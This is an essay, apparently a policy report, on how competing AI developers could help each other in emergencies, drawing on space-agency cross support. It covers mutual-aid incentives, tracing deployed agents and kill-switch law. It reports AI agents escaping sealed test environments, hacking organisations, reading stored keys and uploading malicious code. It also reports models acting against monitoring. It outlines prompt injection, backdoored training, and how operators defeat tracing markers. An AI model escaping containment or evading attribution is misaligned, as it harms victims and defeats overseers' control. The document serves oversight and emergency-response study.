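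The 2015 cybersecurity law fills only part of this gap. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat information and defensive measures, but not over all the practical assistance that its antitrust exemption covers. A developer is therefore better protected from lawsuits when it warns a competitor about a threat than when it sends engineers to help.

Fear of liability can discourage developers from even warning each other. The FMF brief argues that sharing quickly loses its value if companies expect it to expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. A developer that asks for help has to admit that something is wrong, perhaps before it has told its customers or regulators, and the competitor it asks may be the one most likely to benefit from the news.

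### When would a competitor keep its promise?

Even without legal risk, a developer might sign an agreement and then refuse to help. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose companies A and B agree to help each other. Each year, each company has a chance *p* of an emergency in which the other's help would be worth *V*. The helper loses *H*, which includes staff time, delayed work and any secrets that leak. Staying ready costs each company *c* a year, for tests, lawyers and people on call.

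In an average year, a company gains *pV* from the help it receives, loses *pH* from the help it gives and pays *c*. Its yearly surplus is therefore *p*(*V* − *H*) − *c*, and joining is worthwhile if *p*(*V* − *H*) is greater than *c*.

When B calls, however, A has to bear *H* immediately, while its benefits from the agreement come later. If a refusal ends the agreement for good, A compares *H* with the value of all the later surpluses it would lose. If *d* is the weight A gives to next year compared with this year, those surpluses are worth (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *d*/(1 − *d*) times one year's surplus. A keeps its promise if *H* is no greater than that.

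Let *p* be 0.1, *V* 500, *c* 5 and *d* 0.9, with money in millions of dollars. If help costs 50, the yearly surplus is 0.1 × 450 − 5, or 40. The future of the agreement is worth nine times as much, or 360, which is more than the cost of helping, so A helps. The table also shows the effect of changing one of the numbers.

| Case | Cost of helping | Yearly surplus | Value of keeping the agreement | A's decision |
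|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap help | 50 | 40 | 360 | Helps |
| Expensive help | 300 | 15 | 135 | Refuses |
| Cheap help, but emergencies are rarer (*p* = 0.02) | 50 | 4 | 36 | Refuses |
| Cheap help, but next year counts only half (*d* = 0.5) | 50 | 40 | 40 | Refuses |

The surplus is positive in every row, so both companies would have a reason to sign. In three of the four rows, A would still refuse when B called. With the original values of *p*, *V*, *c* and *d*, A stops helping once the cost rises above about 213.

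Space agencies are probably close to the first row, since they give up little by lending antenna time and expect to work together for decades. A developer that had to reveal how its best model works might be in the second row. The last row could describe companies that expect one of them to win in the next year or two, because they would care less about a competitor's goodwill later.

Competition can also discourage A from giving help that costs little. If B's customers would move to A during a long outage, A loses that business by helping. In the example, A would refuse help that cost only 50 if it expected to gain more than about 163 from B's trouble. But A might help B without any agreement if the emergency also threatened A, as when a runaway agent might attack A next or provoke a law that restricted every developer.

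The two companies may also differ in how often they need help. If A has a 0.1 chance of an emergency each year, B has a 0.02 chance, and helping costs the helper 50 each time, then B can expect to gain 10 a year from receiving help, lose 5 from giving it and spend 5 on staying ready, so it gains nothing by joining. The developer with the best security might therefore be the least interested in joining, even though it would be the most useful helper.

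Payment could solve part of the problem. If help costs 300, a payment of at least 165 from the owner would reduce the helper's remaining cost to 135 or less, and the helper would keep its promise. An owner that paid 165 would still gain 335, since the help is worth 500 to it. The companies could agree in advance on a fee for servers and engineers' time, which have market prices, but agreeing on a price for a leaked secret would be much harder.

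The calculation also assumes that everyone can recognise a refusal. But A could say that its engineers were busy or its servers were full, and B might never know whether that was true.

### How mobile carriers help their competitors

American mobile carriers compete with each other, but the law requires them to prepare to carry each other's calls in a disaster. Several large carriers agreed to do this voluntarily in 2016. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made the main commitments compulsory for every carrier that runs its own mobile network, with a deadline of May 2024.

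Under the FCC's rule, each carrier must make roaming agreements in advance with the other carriers it might foreseeably need help from or have to help. Roaming lets a customer's phone use another company's network. The carriers must also test the arrangement and agree to wider mutual aid in emergencies. The FCC can ask to see the agreements.

The duty to provide roaming has limits similar to those in the cross support procedure. The carrier asking for help must have lost its own network and be trying to restore it. The roaming is temporary, and the other carrier can refuse it if it is not technically feasible or would harm service to its own customers. The rule applies only when federal authorities activate it, sometimes at a state's request.

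After Hurricane Helene in September 2024, state authorities told people in western North Carolina that their phones could connect to any carrier's network. Competitors can evidently give each other's customers emergency access on a large scale.

Roaming is much easier to share than an AI model, though. Phones and networks already follow common technical standards, and carriers sell roaming to each other in normal times. A carrier that helps learns little about its competitor's business and gives away no valuable technology. It loses little by helping, so it has little reason to resist the rule.

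A legal duty could also lead A to help when helping is more expensive. If refusing meant a fine of more than 165, A would provide the help that cost 300. For this to work, a regulator would have to be able to tell false excuses from real ones. The FCC knows a good deal about the carriers' networks and already licenses their use of radio frequencies. AI developers have no comparable regulator in the United States, and an outsider would find it hard to judge whether lending a model was safe.

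The carriers' rule therefore suits sharing ordinary resources better than sharing secrets. A similar duty for AI developers might cover emergency contacts, clean servers and help tracing an abusive account. Forcing a company to lend its best unreleased model would be much harder to justify, because the damage to that company could be permanent.

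## Can a deployed model be located and identified as a spacecraft can?

A duty to help trace an abusive account would achieve little if nobody could trace the account. Space agencies rarely have this problem, because an agency asking for help can usually tell the helper where to point its dish and how to recognise the spacecraft's signal. But a company under attack from an AI agent may not know whose model is behind it, let alone where the model is running.

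### Searching for a spacecraft

A spacecraft is one object, and once its engines stop, gravity determines most of its path. Its owner can therefore calculate where it should be hours or days after the last contact. In a low orbit, thin air slows the craft by an amount that changes with the Sun's activity, so predictions become less accurate the further ahead they look.

The owner sends this orbit to the helper in an Orbit Data Message. CCSDS's *Orbit Data Messages* (2009) defines the standard, and the international standards body ISO has adopted a later edition. ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2024) lists four formats. The simplest gives the craft's position and velocity at one moment, and another is a table of positions over time. Three of the formats describe a single spacecraft per file. The fourth, ISO notes, can also describe a parent craft that releases others.

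A satellite's owner can calculate how an error in its estimated orbit will grow. Suppose the satellite is one kilometre higher than its owner thinks. A higher orbit is longer and slower, so the satellite falls another 3π kilometres, or about 9.4, behind its predicted position on each orbit. After eight orbits, or about thirteen hours, it is about 75 kilometres behind, which at 7.5 kilometres per second is a delay of about 10 seconds.

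From a station 1,000 kilometres away that sees the gap side-on, the satellite is about 4.3 degrees from its predicted place. A 15-metre dish receiving at 2.2 gigahertz has a beam about 0.64 degrees wide, so if it pointed at the predicted place it would miss the satellite by almost seven beam widths. If the owner doesn't know whether the satellite is early or late, the station has to search 4.3 degrees in both directions, which takes about 14 beams. If the satellite could be equally far off to the side, the station has to search a full circle, which takes roughly 180 beams. Covering the whole sky above the station would take about 65,000 beams.

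The search is therefore finite, and the station's operators can work out beforehand whether they have time to finish. At five seconds per beam, searching the line takes just over a minute. Searching the circle takes fifteen minutes, nearly twice as long as a typical pass in low orbit. Once they find a signal, its frequency and the spacecraft number in its telemetry show whether it comes from the right spacecraft.

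The method can fail if something changes the orbit after the last good measurement and the craft also stops transmitting. NASA last heard from MAVEN on 6 December 2025, before it passed behind Mars. A fragment of telemetry that NASA later recovered from its recordings indicated that the craft was spinning unusually fast and that its orbit had changed. The review board concluded that the spin had caused the batteries to drain. NASA had never before accidentally lost a spacecraft in orbit around another planet, according to *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?* (Stahl, 2026). Even so, MAVEN was a single object, presumably still somewhere around Mars.

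### Where is a deployed model?

A deployed model can run in many places at once. Claude, for example, is served by Anthropic directly and through Google's and Amazon's clouds, and Amazon's service can send a customer's request to any of several regions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the logs cloud companies offer show which region handled a request but not which machine ran the model. Copies also start and stop with demand, so knowing where a model was running an hour ago does little to help locate it now.

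Suppose a hotel chain notices an agent trying thousands of passwords on its booking site. The agent's program runs on a rented machine in one country. It reaches a model through a reseller, which passes the requests to a cloud host, and the host picks a data centre. The hotel chain sees only the rented machine's address. The program may also use different models on different days. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found nine that let customers choose among models from different providers.

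The hotel needs attribution, which means finding out whose model, account or agent is behind an observed action. Somebody with the authority to stop the agent can then do so. Knowing where the weights are stored is of little use to the hotel.

Open weights make location and attribution harder. Nobody can recall them after release, and their developer keeps no list of who is running them. When Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own servers, Z.ai had no obvious way of knowing, and an attacker could have used the same model just as privately.

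No single record locates and identifies a deployed model the way an orbit message does a spacecraft, but four kinds of record could each provide part of that information.

| Record | What it could find | Who holds it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and request logs | The account and session behind a request | The developer or cloud host serving the model | The holder deletes them, or has no clue to search for |
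| Deployment register | The company offering a model or agent, and a contact there | A regulator or industry body | Entries are missing or old, and do not cover single copies |
| Agent identifiers | The agent or company that sent a request | The issuer, and the sites the agent visits | Agents omit them, copy them or act through someone else's system |
| Cloud customer records | The customer renting the machines | Cloud hosts | Customers split their work or give false details |

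### Account and request logs

Request logs are the most promising of these records because they connect the text a model received to an account, but they don't last long. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that some customers can arrange for it to retain nothing. Google's cloud keeps such logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. If a report took twelve weeks to arrive, as in the Medicare case, only the 90-day logs would still exist.

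The developer also has to know what to look for. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that the victim sees what the agent does in the outside world and the developer sees the account, but neither sees both. They cite the Hugging Face intrusion as an example.

The proposed solution is to put a marker in something the agent will read. An authority acting for the victim, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, might slip an invented reference code into a reply to the agent, note the time, and then ask each developer to search its logs for that code within a few minutes of that time. Because each developer does the search itself, the authority doesn't see other customers' conversations.

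An exact code works well if the agent's operator isn't trying to hide. An operator who is can use software to reword everything before it reaches the model, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore use properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. The authority secretly picks several from a long list, and the developer looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The table shows how many marked sessions the method found with five properties.

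| Setting | No evasion | Operator rewords everything | Operator knows the list and rewrites each property | False matches among unmarked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

These are good results for a new method, but Chocron and colleagues did not test it on a developer's real logs. Their conversations were synthetic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

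Even a false match rate of 1.5% would leave the developer with about 150 unmarked conversations to sort through if 10,000 were active in the search window. Requiring six of nine properties to match would reduce that to about 20 but miss a fifth of the marked conversations. Marking the agent's input a second time with different properties should help more. If the errors were independent, only about two unmarked conversations would match both times. A ground station similarly improves an uncertain orbit estimate by tracking the satellite on another pass.

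The authority also has to make sure the agent encounters the marker. That is easy if the agent answers messages. Otherwise the authority has to predict which site or person the agent will contact next, which Chocron and colleagues call estimating its trajectory. An agent working through a company's staff list may be fairly predictable. But an agent's next move can't be calculated from laws of motion, as a spacecraft's can, and the marker won't locate the agent if it is put in the wrong place.

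Developers can find an exact match by searching for any distinctive text the agent has already read, so a planted code isn't always necessary. In July 2026, Hugging Face could in principle have sent developers an unusual line from a file the agents had opened, along with the time. This would have identified OpenAI only if OpenAI had searched the records of its internal tests as well as its customers' requests.

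### Deployment registers

A register of deployed models and agents would mainly help a victim find out whom to call. No register covers them all, and the AI Agent Index shows how hard it would be to complete one. Its researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, including contacts and ways to stop the agent, and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the rest, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

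A regulator could compel answers, which would fill many of the gaps. But its register would still list products, so the hotel could look up the agent's maker but not the customer who had set the agent to guess passwords. OpenAI's unreleased research model would probably not have been in a public register.

### Identifiers for agents

Agents could instead carry identification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving each agent a unique identifier that others can verify, with credentials that expire and cannot be transferred. Under its guidance, the model's developer would vouch for the model, the agent's developer would build the system that issues credentials, and the business using the agent would keep them up to date. A victim could trace an action from end to end only if all three did this.

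Few agents in the AI Agent Index came close to this. Seven of the 30 published a stable name and a range of network addresses that websites could recognise them by, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could check where they came from. *FP-Agent* (2026) adds that websites cannot distinguish many browsing agents from people by name and address alone.

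Agents that identify themselves honestly can also be worse off. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited thousands of popular sites with software that differed only in the name it gave. When it gave the name of ChatGPT's agent, 21% of sites refused it, compared with 0.5% when it gave Firefox's. Anthropic's real web fetcher, using one of the company's published addresses, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. Operators therefore have a reason to prove their identity if they can, and to pretend to be a browser if they can't.

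*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a valid signature authenticates the sender but doesn't show that a language model is acting, since an ordinary script could use the same identity. This matters little in an emergency, when the victim mainly needs to know whom to call. A hijacked system is a more serious problem. If the application that OpenAI's agents took over at Modal Labs had signed its traffic, the signature would have pointed to Modal's customer rather than to OpenAI.

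Websites can also try to recognise agents that do not identify themselves. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded how six kinds of agent connected to a test site, moved the mouse and typed. The network traffic of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT was almost identical, but their behaviour on the page differed enough for a classifier to identify every session correctly. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that behaviour cannot identify an individual agent, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time. This is compatible with the result from Kang and colleagues, who identified only the type of agent.

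Knowing the agent's type might not be enough for the hotel. Three of the six agents in the test ran on the same OpenAI model and the classifier still distinguished them, so it was evidently recognising the software around the model. The hotel could learn which program was attacking, but not necessarily which developer's model was running it, and certainly not whose account was being used. Kang and colleagues also did not test the classifier against agents that disguise their behaviour, leaving that for future work.

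In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. The later experiments give reason to hope that agents can be identified when their operators cooperate, but much less reason when an operator wants to stay hidden.

### Cloud customer records

If someone is running stolen or open weights on rented machines, the developer has no request logs to search, but the cloud host knows who is paying. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that would use billing and allocation records to calculate how much computing each customer had used. Providers would report twice a year, which is far too slow for an emergency, but the records exist from the moment a customer rents the machines.

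They show how much computing was done, but not what it was for. A large bill might come from a runaway model or a film studio. Looking inside a customer's rented machines raises privacy problems, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that monitoring customers who run their own models might require technical advances. A customer can also spread work over several providers or countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so that no single provider sees all of it.

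The name on the account may be false too. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed making cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, when the AGORA database collected its text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. None of these records would reveal a model running on machines that the attacker owns.

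### A model on its developer's own servers

A developer that serves a model only from its own servers could argue that it doesn't need to search for copies, because it has a list of its machines and can query all of them within seconds. It could locate thousands of copies before a ground station found one satellite, which may first have to rise above the horizon.

This is true as long as the list is complete. Even on its own systems, OpenAI was still finding a version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack nine days after tracing it. The reply also applies to fewer models than it might seem, because developers such as Anthropic sell access through other companies' clouds. It no longer applies once somebody steals the weights.

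Finding the copies doesn't show which of them is doing harm either. In July OpenAI knew where its tests were running, but not what its agents were doing at Hugging Face. Shutting down a model would stop new instructions, but an ordinary program an agent had left on a victim's servers could keep running.

Any helper with a suitable dish can use a spacecraft's orbit data, but a developer's list of its servers is useful mainly to that developer. Developer A would be unwise to send its list to a competitor, developer B, and B couldn't use it to identify the account behind an attack. B would have to send A the time of the attack and some text that the attacking agent had read, then wait for A to search its logs.

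## Can control of a model be lent without giving it away?

Once A has found the account, A can normally suspend it without B's help. A would have to give B some power over its model only if A's own controls had failed. Space agencies regularly let each other help control their spacecraft, and the risk is small because the helper only relays commands.

### Forwarding commands that the station cannot forge

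The Space Link Extension protocols, which connect a ground station to the owner's control centre, include a service for forwarding commands. CCSDS's *Space Link Extension* (2022), a draft of the standard, describes a typical session. The control centre logs on to the station's system at the agreed time and sends each command as a finished block of bits with a sequence number. It can set the earliest and latest times for transmitting each block. The station stores the block until it is due, then transmits it. After the last command, the control centre stops the service and logs off.

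Either side can break off the session at any time. The station then finishes the block it is transmitting and discards the rest. If the line to the control centre fails, the station can instead keep transmitting its stored commands, provided the two sides chose that setting beforehand.

This service protects only the ground part of the route. An intruder who took over the connection could overwrite the commands before they reached the antenna, so the owner needs protection that extends to the spacecraft. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) describes such protection. The control centre and the spacecraft share a secret key, which the owner can load before launch. The control centre calculates an authentication code from the key, the command and a counter that rises with each command, and attaches the code to the command. The spacecraft repeats the calculation and accepts the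 command only if the codes match and the counter has gone up.

The station never holds the key, so if its staff replaced Petrel's command to slow the tumbling with one to fire the thrusters, the code would no longer match. A guess at a 128-bit code would have about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right. Resending an old command would fail because of the counter. The owner can also encrypt commands to keep them private, but encryption alone does not prevent tampering. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (Yasmin, Esteves-Verissimo and Shoker, 2026) points out that shared keys become hard to distribute as satellite networks grow to hundreds or thousands of nodes.

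A hostile station could still do harm by withholding a command or sending it late, since the spacecraft checks the counter but not the time. Some messages that manage the radio link have no authentication, so an attacker could interrupt a session until the owner reset it. CCSDS accepts these risks partly because trust between its agencies is "taken for granted", an assumption that competing AI developers could hardly make.

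Many spacecraft lack even this protection. When researchers at Ruhr University Bochum (2023) surveyed 19 satellite developers, only a few said they encrypted or authenticated their links. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) also found systems with weak protection for commands. Security software can be faulty too. AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)* describes a critical flaw that went unnoticed for three years in the authentication code of a program that secures NASA's spacecraft links.

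Aerospace Corporation's *Secure Command Mode(s)* warns that backup channels may be less secure than the main one, and that an attacker could block the main channel to force an operator onto the backup. An emergency route into an AI developer's systems could have the same weakness.

### Who controls a deployed model?

Petrel's control centre can read the satellite's condition, decide what to do, send an authenticated command and check the result, but no single party can do all of this for an agent that works through other companies' systems.

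| Party | What it can do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Change the model and its safeguards, read its own logs, suspend accounts | Control of the customer's program and of what the agent has already done |
| Cloud host | Cut off servers, storage and network connections | Knowledge of which requests are harmful |
| Business customer | Stop the agent's program, change its standing instructions, remove its tools | The weights and the developer's other controls |
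| End user | End a session, withdraw passwords | A view of the agent's other sessions |
| Services the agent uses | Block the agent's access, refuse or reverse its actions | Knowledge of why the agent is acting and often of whose model it uses |

If an airline's AI booking agent starts cancelling and refunding valid tickets, the model's developer can suspend the airline's account, which stops the agent from planning further steps. But refunds the bank has already accepted will still go through unless the bank stops them, and only the airline knows which tickets were valid. Suspending the account may also shut down the airline's check-in assistant if it uses the same account. If the airline buys the model through a cloud host, the developer may have to ask the host to act.

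A helper that took over the developer's controls would therefore not control the whole agent. Like the developer, it would need the airline and the bank to cooperate.

The agent also cannot authenticate its instructions as a spacecraft can. Software around the model can check who sent a message, but the model itself receives text and has no secret key to verify it with. An instruction hidden in a web page can therefore influence the agent even though neither the developer nor the airline approved it. Some models have also acted against monitoring or their instructions, which a spacecraft does not do. An emergency stop should therefore work without the model's cooperation and from machines the model cannot reach.

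B could come closest to lending a ground station by forwarding A's signed orders to A's servers. B could not forge the orders, and A would give away almost nothing. This would help if A's office network were down or under an intruder's control, but A could rent a clean connection elsewhere. Most of the help that only a competitor could give requires more access.

### From ordinary queries to a copy of the weights

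A developer can give a competitor access to its model in several ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how much power each gives over the model.

| Access | Use in an emergency | What the competitor learns | Harm if misused | Can the owner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Repairing software, reading logs | What any customer can learn | Copying the model's abilities | Yes, except for answers already given |
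| Queries with relaxed safeguards | Analysing real attack code | What the model can do without its usual limits | Help with attacks or weapons | Yes, except for answers already given |
| Logs | Tracing an agent and its actions | Customers' data and how they use the model | Loss of privacy, stolen passwords | No, once the competitor has read them |
| Suspending an account | Cutting off one harmful customer | That the customer exists | One customer loses service | Yes |
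| Stopping inference | Halting a model when its owner is locked out | Little beyond the fact of the emergency | Every customer loses service | Yes, but the lost hours are gone |
| Further training | Removing a dangerous behaviour | How the model responds to training | Hidden changes to the model | Yes, if the owner kept a clean copy |
| Copying the weights | Running the model when its owner's servers have failed | Nearly everything about the finished model | Permanent theft, use without safeguards | No |

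Some kinds of access lower in the table put fewer of the owner's secrets at risk than those above them. Ordinary queries give B no power over A's servers, but B can learn from every answer. If B could stop inference, it could cost A a day's revenue but would learn almost nothing about how the model works. The power to stop a model is therefore easier to lend to a competitor than it first appears, as long as A can prevent false orders.

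Hugging Face needed relaxed safeguards in July 2026, when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs. A developer could relax only the limits that obstruct such work and keep others, such as those on biological weapons. It could also restrict access to named engineers and record their queries. But an engineer repairing a flaw may need the model to show how an attacker would exploit it, and that answer is equally useful to an attacker.

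A rarely has to hand over its logs or the power to suspend accounts, since it can search the logs and decide on suspensions itself. B must then rely on A's honesty and ability to search, so the two companies might want an outside investigator to check the result.

Further training is less suitable for emergencies. B could submit training examples through an interface without seeing the weights, but A would then have to test whether the new version was safe. A few misleading examples might teach the model to behave badly only when a particular phrase appears in its input, and ordinary tests could miss this. Restoring an earlier version is usually faster, and A can do it alone.

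Copying the weights is quick and permanent. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second line could transfer in about thirteen minutes. A space agency's access to another agency's mission ends when it turns its antenna away, but B would still have the weights after the emergency. Chips that keep data encrypted while they work could let B run the model while making the weights hard to read. The companies would have to install and test such a system beforehand, and A would have to trust that B's engineers could not defeat it.

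### Learning from another model's answers

The main commercial risk of letting a competitor query a model is distillation. The competitor sends the stronger model a large number of questions and saves the answers. It then adjusts its own model's weights to make those answers more probable. For a question *x* and an answer made of text fragments *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ, training reduces

−[log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, … *y*ₙ₋₁)],

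where P is the probability that the weaker model gives to each fragment after the question and the fragments before it. If the weaker model gives the right fragment a probability of 0.1, that fragment adds about 2.3 to the total. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to about 0.7. Over millions of answers, the weaker model can pick up some of the stronger one's abilities without its developer ever seeing the stronger model's weights.

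Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when competitors distil those models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which need not look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic also warned that copied models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

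In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation was common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. In September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), backed Anthropic in a joint advisory on distillation that named six companies, including all four that Anthropic had accused. Later that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

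The agencies describe requests that are harder to trace because they reach the models through cloud providers and resellers. Companies can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. A developer that lends its model in an emergency therefore has to consider both who asks the questions and who keeps the answers afterwards.

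A limit on the number of requests would reduce the risk. If B's engineers sent A's model 20,000 requests during a two-day repair, that would be one eight-hundredth of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation. If B instead ran automated agents that sent ten requests a second, it would collect about 1.7 million answers in the same two days, more than a tenth of that total. The number of requests is only a rough guide to the risk, because a few thousand detailed answers about one difficult skill might be more useful to B than a million ordinary ones.

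### Requiring two keys out of three

A could lend B the power to stop A's model without letting B use that power alone. Under shared authorisation, three parties each hold a key, and any two together can order a stop. A could still stop its model through its ordinary controls, and the shared order would be for when those controls had failed.

Suppose A, B and an independent security organisation, C, each have a digital signing key on a separate device. A installs a small computer, the stop controller, that can disconnect groups of A's servers. The controller stores only the three matching public keys, which can check signatures but not create them. A's models cannot reach the controller, which has its own network connection.

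At 02:10 one Sunday, an agent that maintains A's servers replaces the login rules and locks out A's engineers. A's duty manager writes an order to disconnect server group 7. The order expires at 03:30 and has a number so that nobody can reuse it. The manager signs it and phones B. B's duty officer calls back on a phone number already on file, confirms the details and signs the same order at 02:40. The controller checks both signatures, the order's number and the time, and disconnects the servers a minute later. A's staff then rebuild the login system and reconnect the servers by hand.

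B has not seen the weights or any customer's data, and its key cannot restart or change the model. As with a spacecraft command, the signatures show who gave the order and the number prevents anyone from repeating it. But unlike a ground station, which only forwards the owner's commands, B has taken part in the decision to stop A's model.

If A's manager didn't answer the phone, B and C could order the stop without A. That could be valuable if an intruder had cut off A's staff, but A may be unwilling to let a competitor and an outside body shut down its business. The contract would also raise an antitrust problem, because it would let one competitor limit another's output. A could insist that its signature always be one of the two, but then nobody could use the system when A was unable to sign.

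The choice of rule also affects how easily a thief can order a stop and how often a genuine order fails. The table assumes that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and that each holder has a 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the three holders as independent.

| Who has to sign | Chance in a year that thieves can order a stop | Chance that a genuine order fails |
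|---|---|---|
| One particular holder | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

Under a two-of-three rule, the chance of theft is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The rule does better than a single key holder on both measures. The advantage shrinks if one fault can expose several keys. If all three holders bought the same device, and each year there was a 0.2% chance of a flaw that revealed every key, the risk of theft would rise nearly eightfold, to about 0.23%. The holders should keep their signing keys off ordinary servers, where an agent might read them, as OpenAI's agents read stored keys in July 2026.

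If A's staff were out of reach, an attacker might trick B and C into signing a stop order, without stealing any keys, by forging logs that showed A's model attacking a hospital. The stop could then cut off other hospitals that were using the model safely. B and C can reduce this risk by asking the supposed victim for confirmation, though each call delays a stop that may be urgent. Orders that cover only one group of servers also limit the damage from a mistake.

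The controller could also be attacked. Someone with physical access to it might disconnect the servers without any signatures, or disable the controller so that a genuine order had no effect. A would have to test the controller regularly on servers A could do without for an hour. Even a working controller would affect only A's own servers, and would not stop copies of the model running elsewhere.

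Shared authorisation is much less useful for access that A cannot withdraw. Two key holders could approve a transfer of the weights to B, and their signatures would prove that they had agreed. But thirteen minutes later B would have its own copy, and the key holders could not take it back.

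## Who acts when the owner does not ask for help?

Under a two-of-three rule, B and C could stop A's model while A's staff were out of reach, but only because A had installed the stop controller beforehand. The cross support procedure relies on the owner even more, because the helper does nothing until the owner declares an emergency. That is reasonable for spacecraft, since the owner bears most of the loss and has a strong reason to ask for help. When an AI model causes harm, people other than its developer may bear most of it. The developer may not know about the harm, may not think it justifies a shutdown, or may refuse to act.

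### Unaware and unwilling owners

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after the agents had finished. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the news prompted Anthropic to look for similar escapes, and it found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked three organisations, beginning as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission and had uploaded malicious code to a software repository. Anthropic could not have asked for help at the time because it had not noticed the escapes.

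An owner may also see the warning signs and misjudge them. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about suspicious activity on 27 June and decided not to stop the test. If the same warning had come from a competitor, they might have trusted it less, since a competitor could gain customers from a shutdown.

There seems to be no public case of a developer knowingly letting its model do serious harm, but a developer could have a financial reason to do so. Suppose developer A's model earns $5 million a day, and A receives a report that one of its agents is damaging other companies' systems. A thinks there is a 10% chance that the report is true. If it is, each further day will cost A $10 million in lawsuits and lost trust, and cost everyone else $200 million. A's own expected loss is $1 million a day, less than the model earns, so A keeps it running. The total expected loss, including A's, is $21 million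 a day, more than four times what the model earns.

A voluntary agreement between competitors handles these cases badly because its members promise to help when asked, and here the owner doesn't ask. If B had traced the agent to A, it could warn A, which would help if A was unaware of the problem. If A disagreed with the warning, B could do little more, and a contract that let B stop A's model would raise the antitrust problem again. A could also leave the agreement, and the victims might not belong to it.

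A government can compel a developer to act, and it does not compete with the developer for customers. The American government used this kind of power in June 2026, when the Department of Commerce made Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline because of their hacking abilities. The department had to "awkwardly use an export law", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

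### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill, H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

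The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, that would be 50 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about seven months. If the price fell to $1, a developer could use twice as much computing before the bill applied to its model. The department would have to update its definitions every year, so it could correct for falling prices.

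The bill covers a company that meets three conditions: it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one; it offers the system to others through an API or hosted service; and, with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. These conditions do not depend on who trained the model, so the bill could cover a cloud host that sells access to another company's model. It probably would not cover a host that only rents out the servers, or a developer that publishes its weights and earns little from running the model itself. A new company that released a powerful model in January 2027 would not meet the revenue condition until 2028, unless the department changed that condition.

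Companies under the bill would have to be able to:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

The option to suspend a single account matters because most customers may be using the model safely. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Its rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law.

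The power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", which has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Any of these events would qualify:

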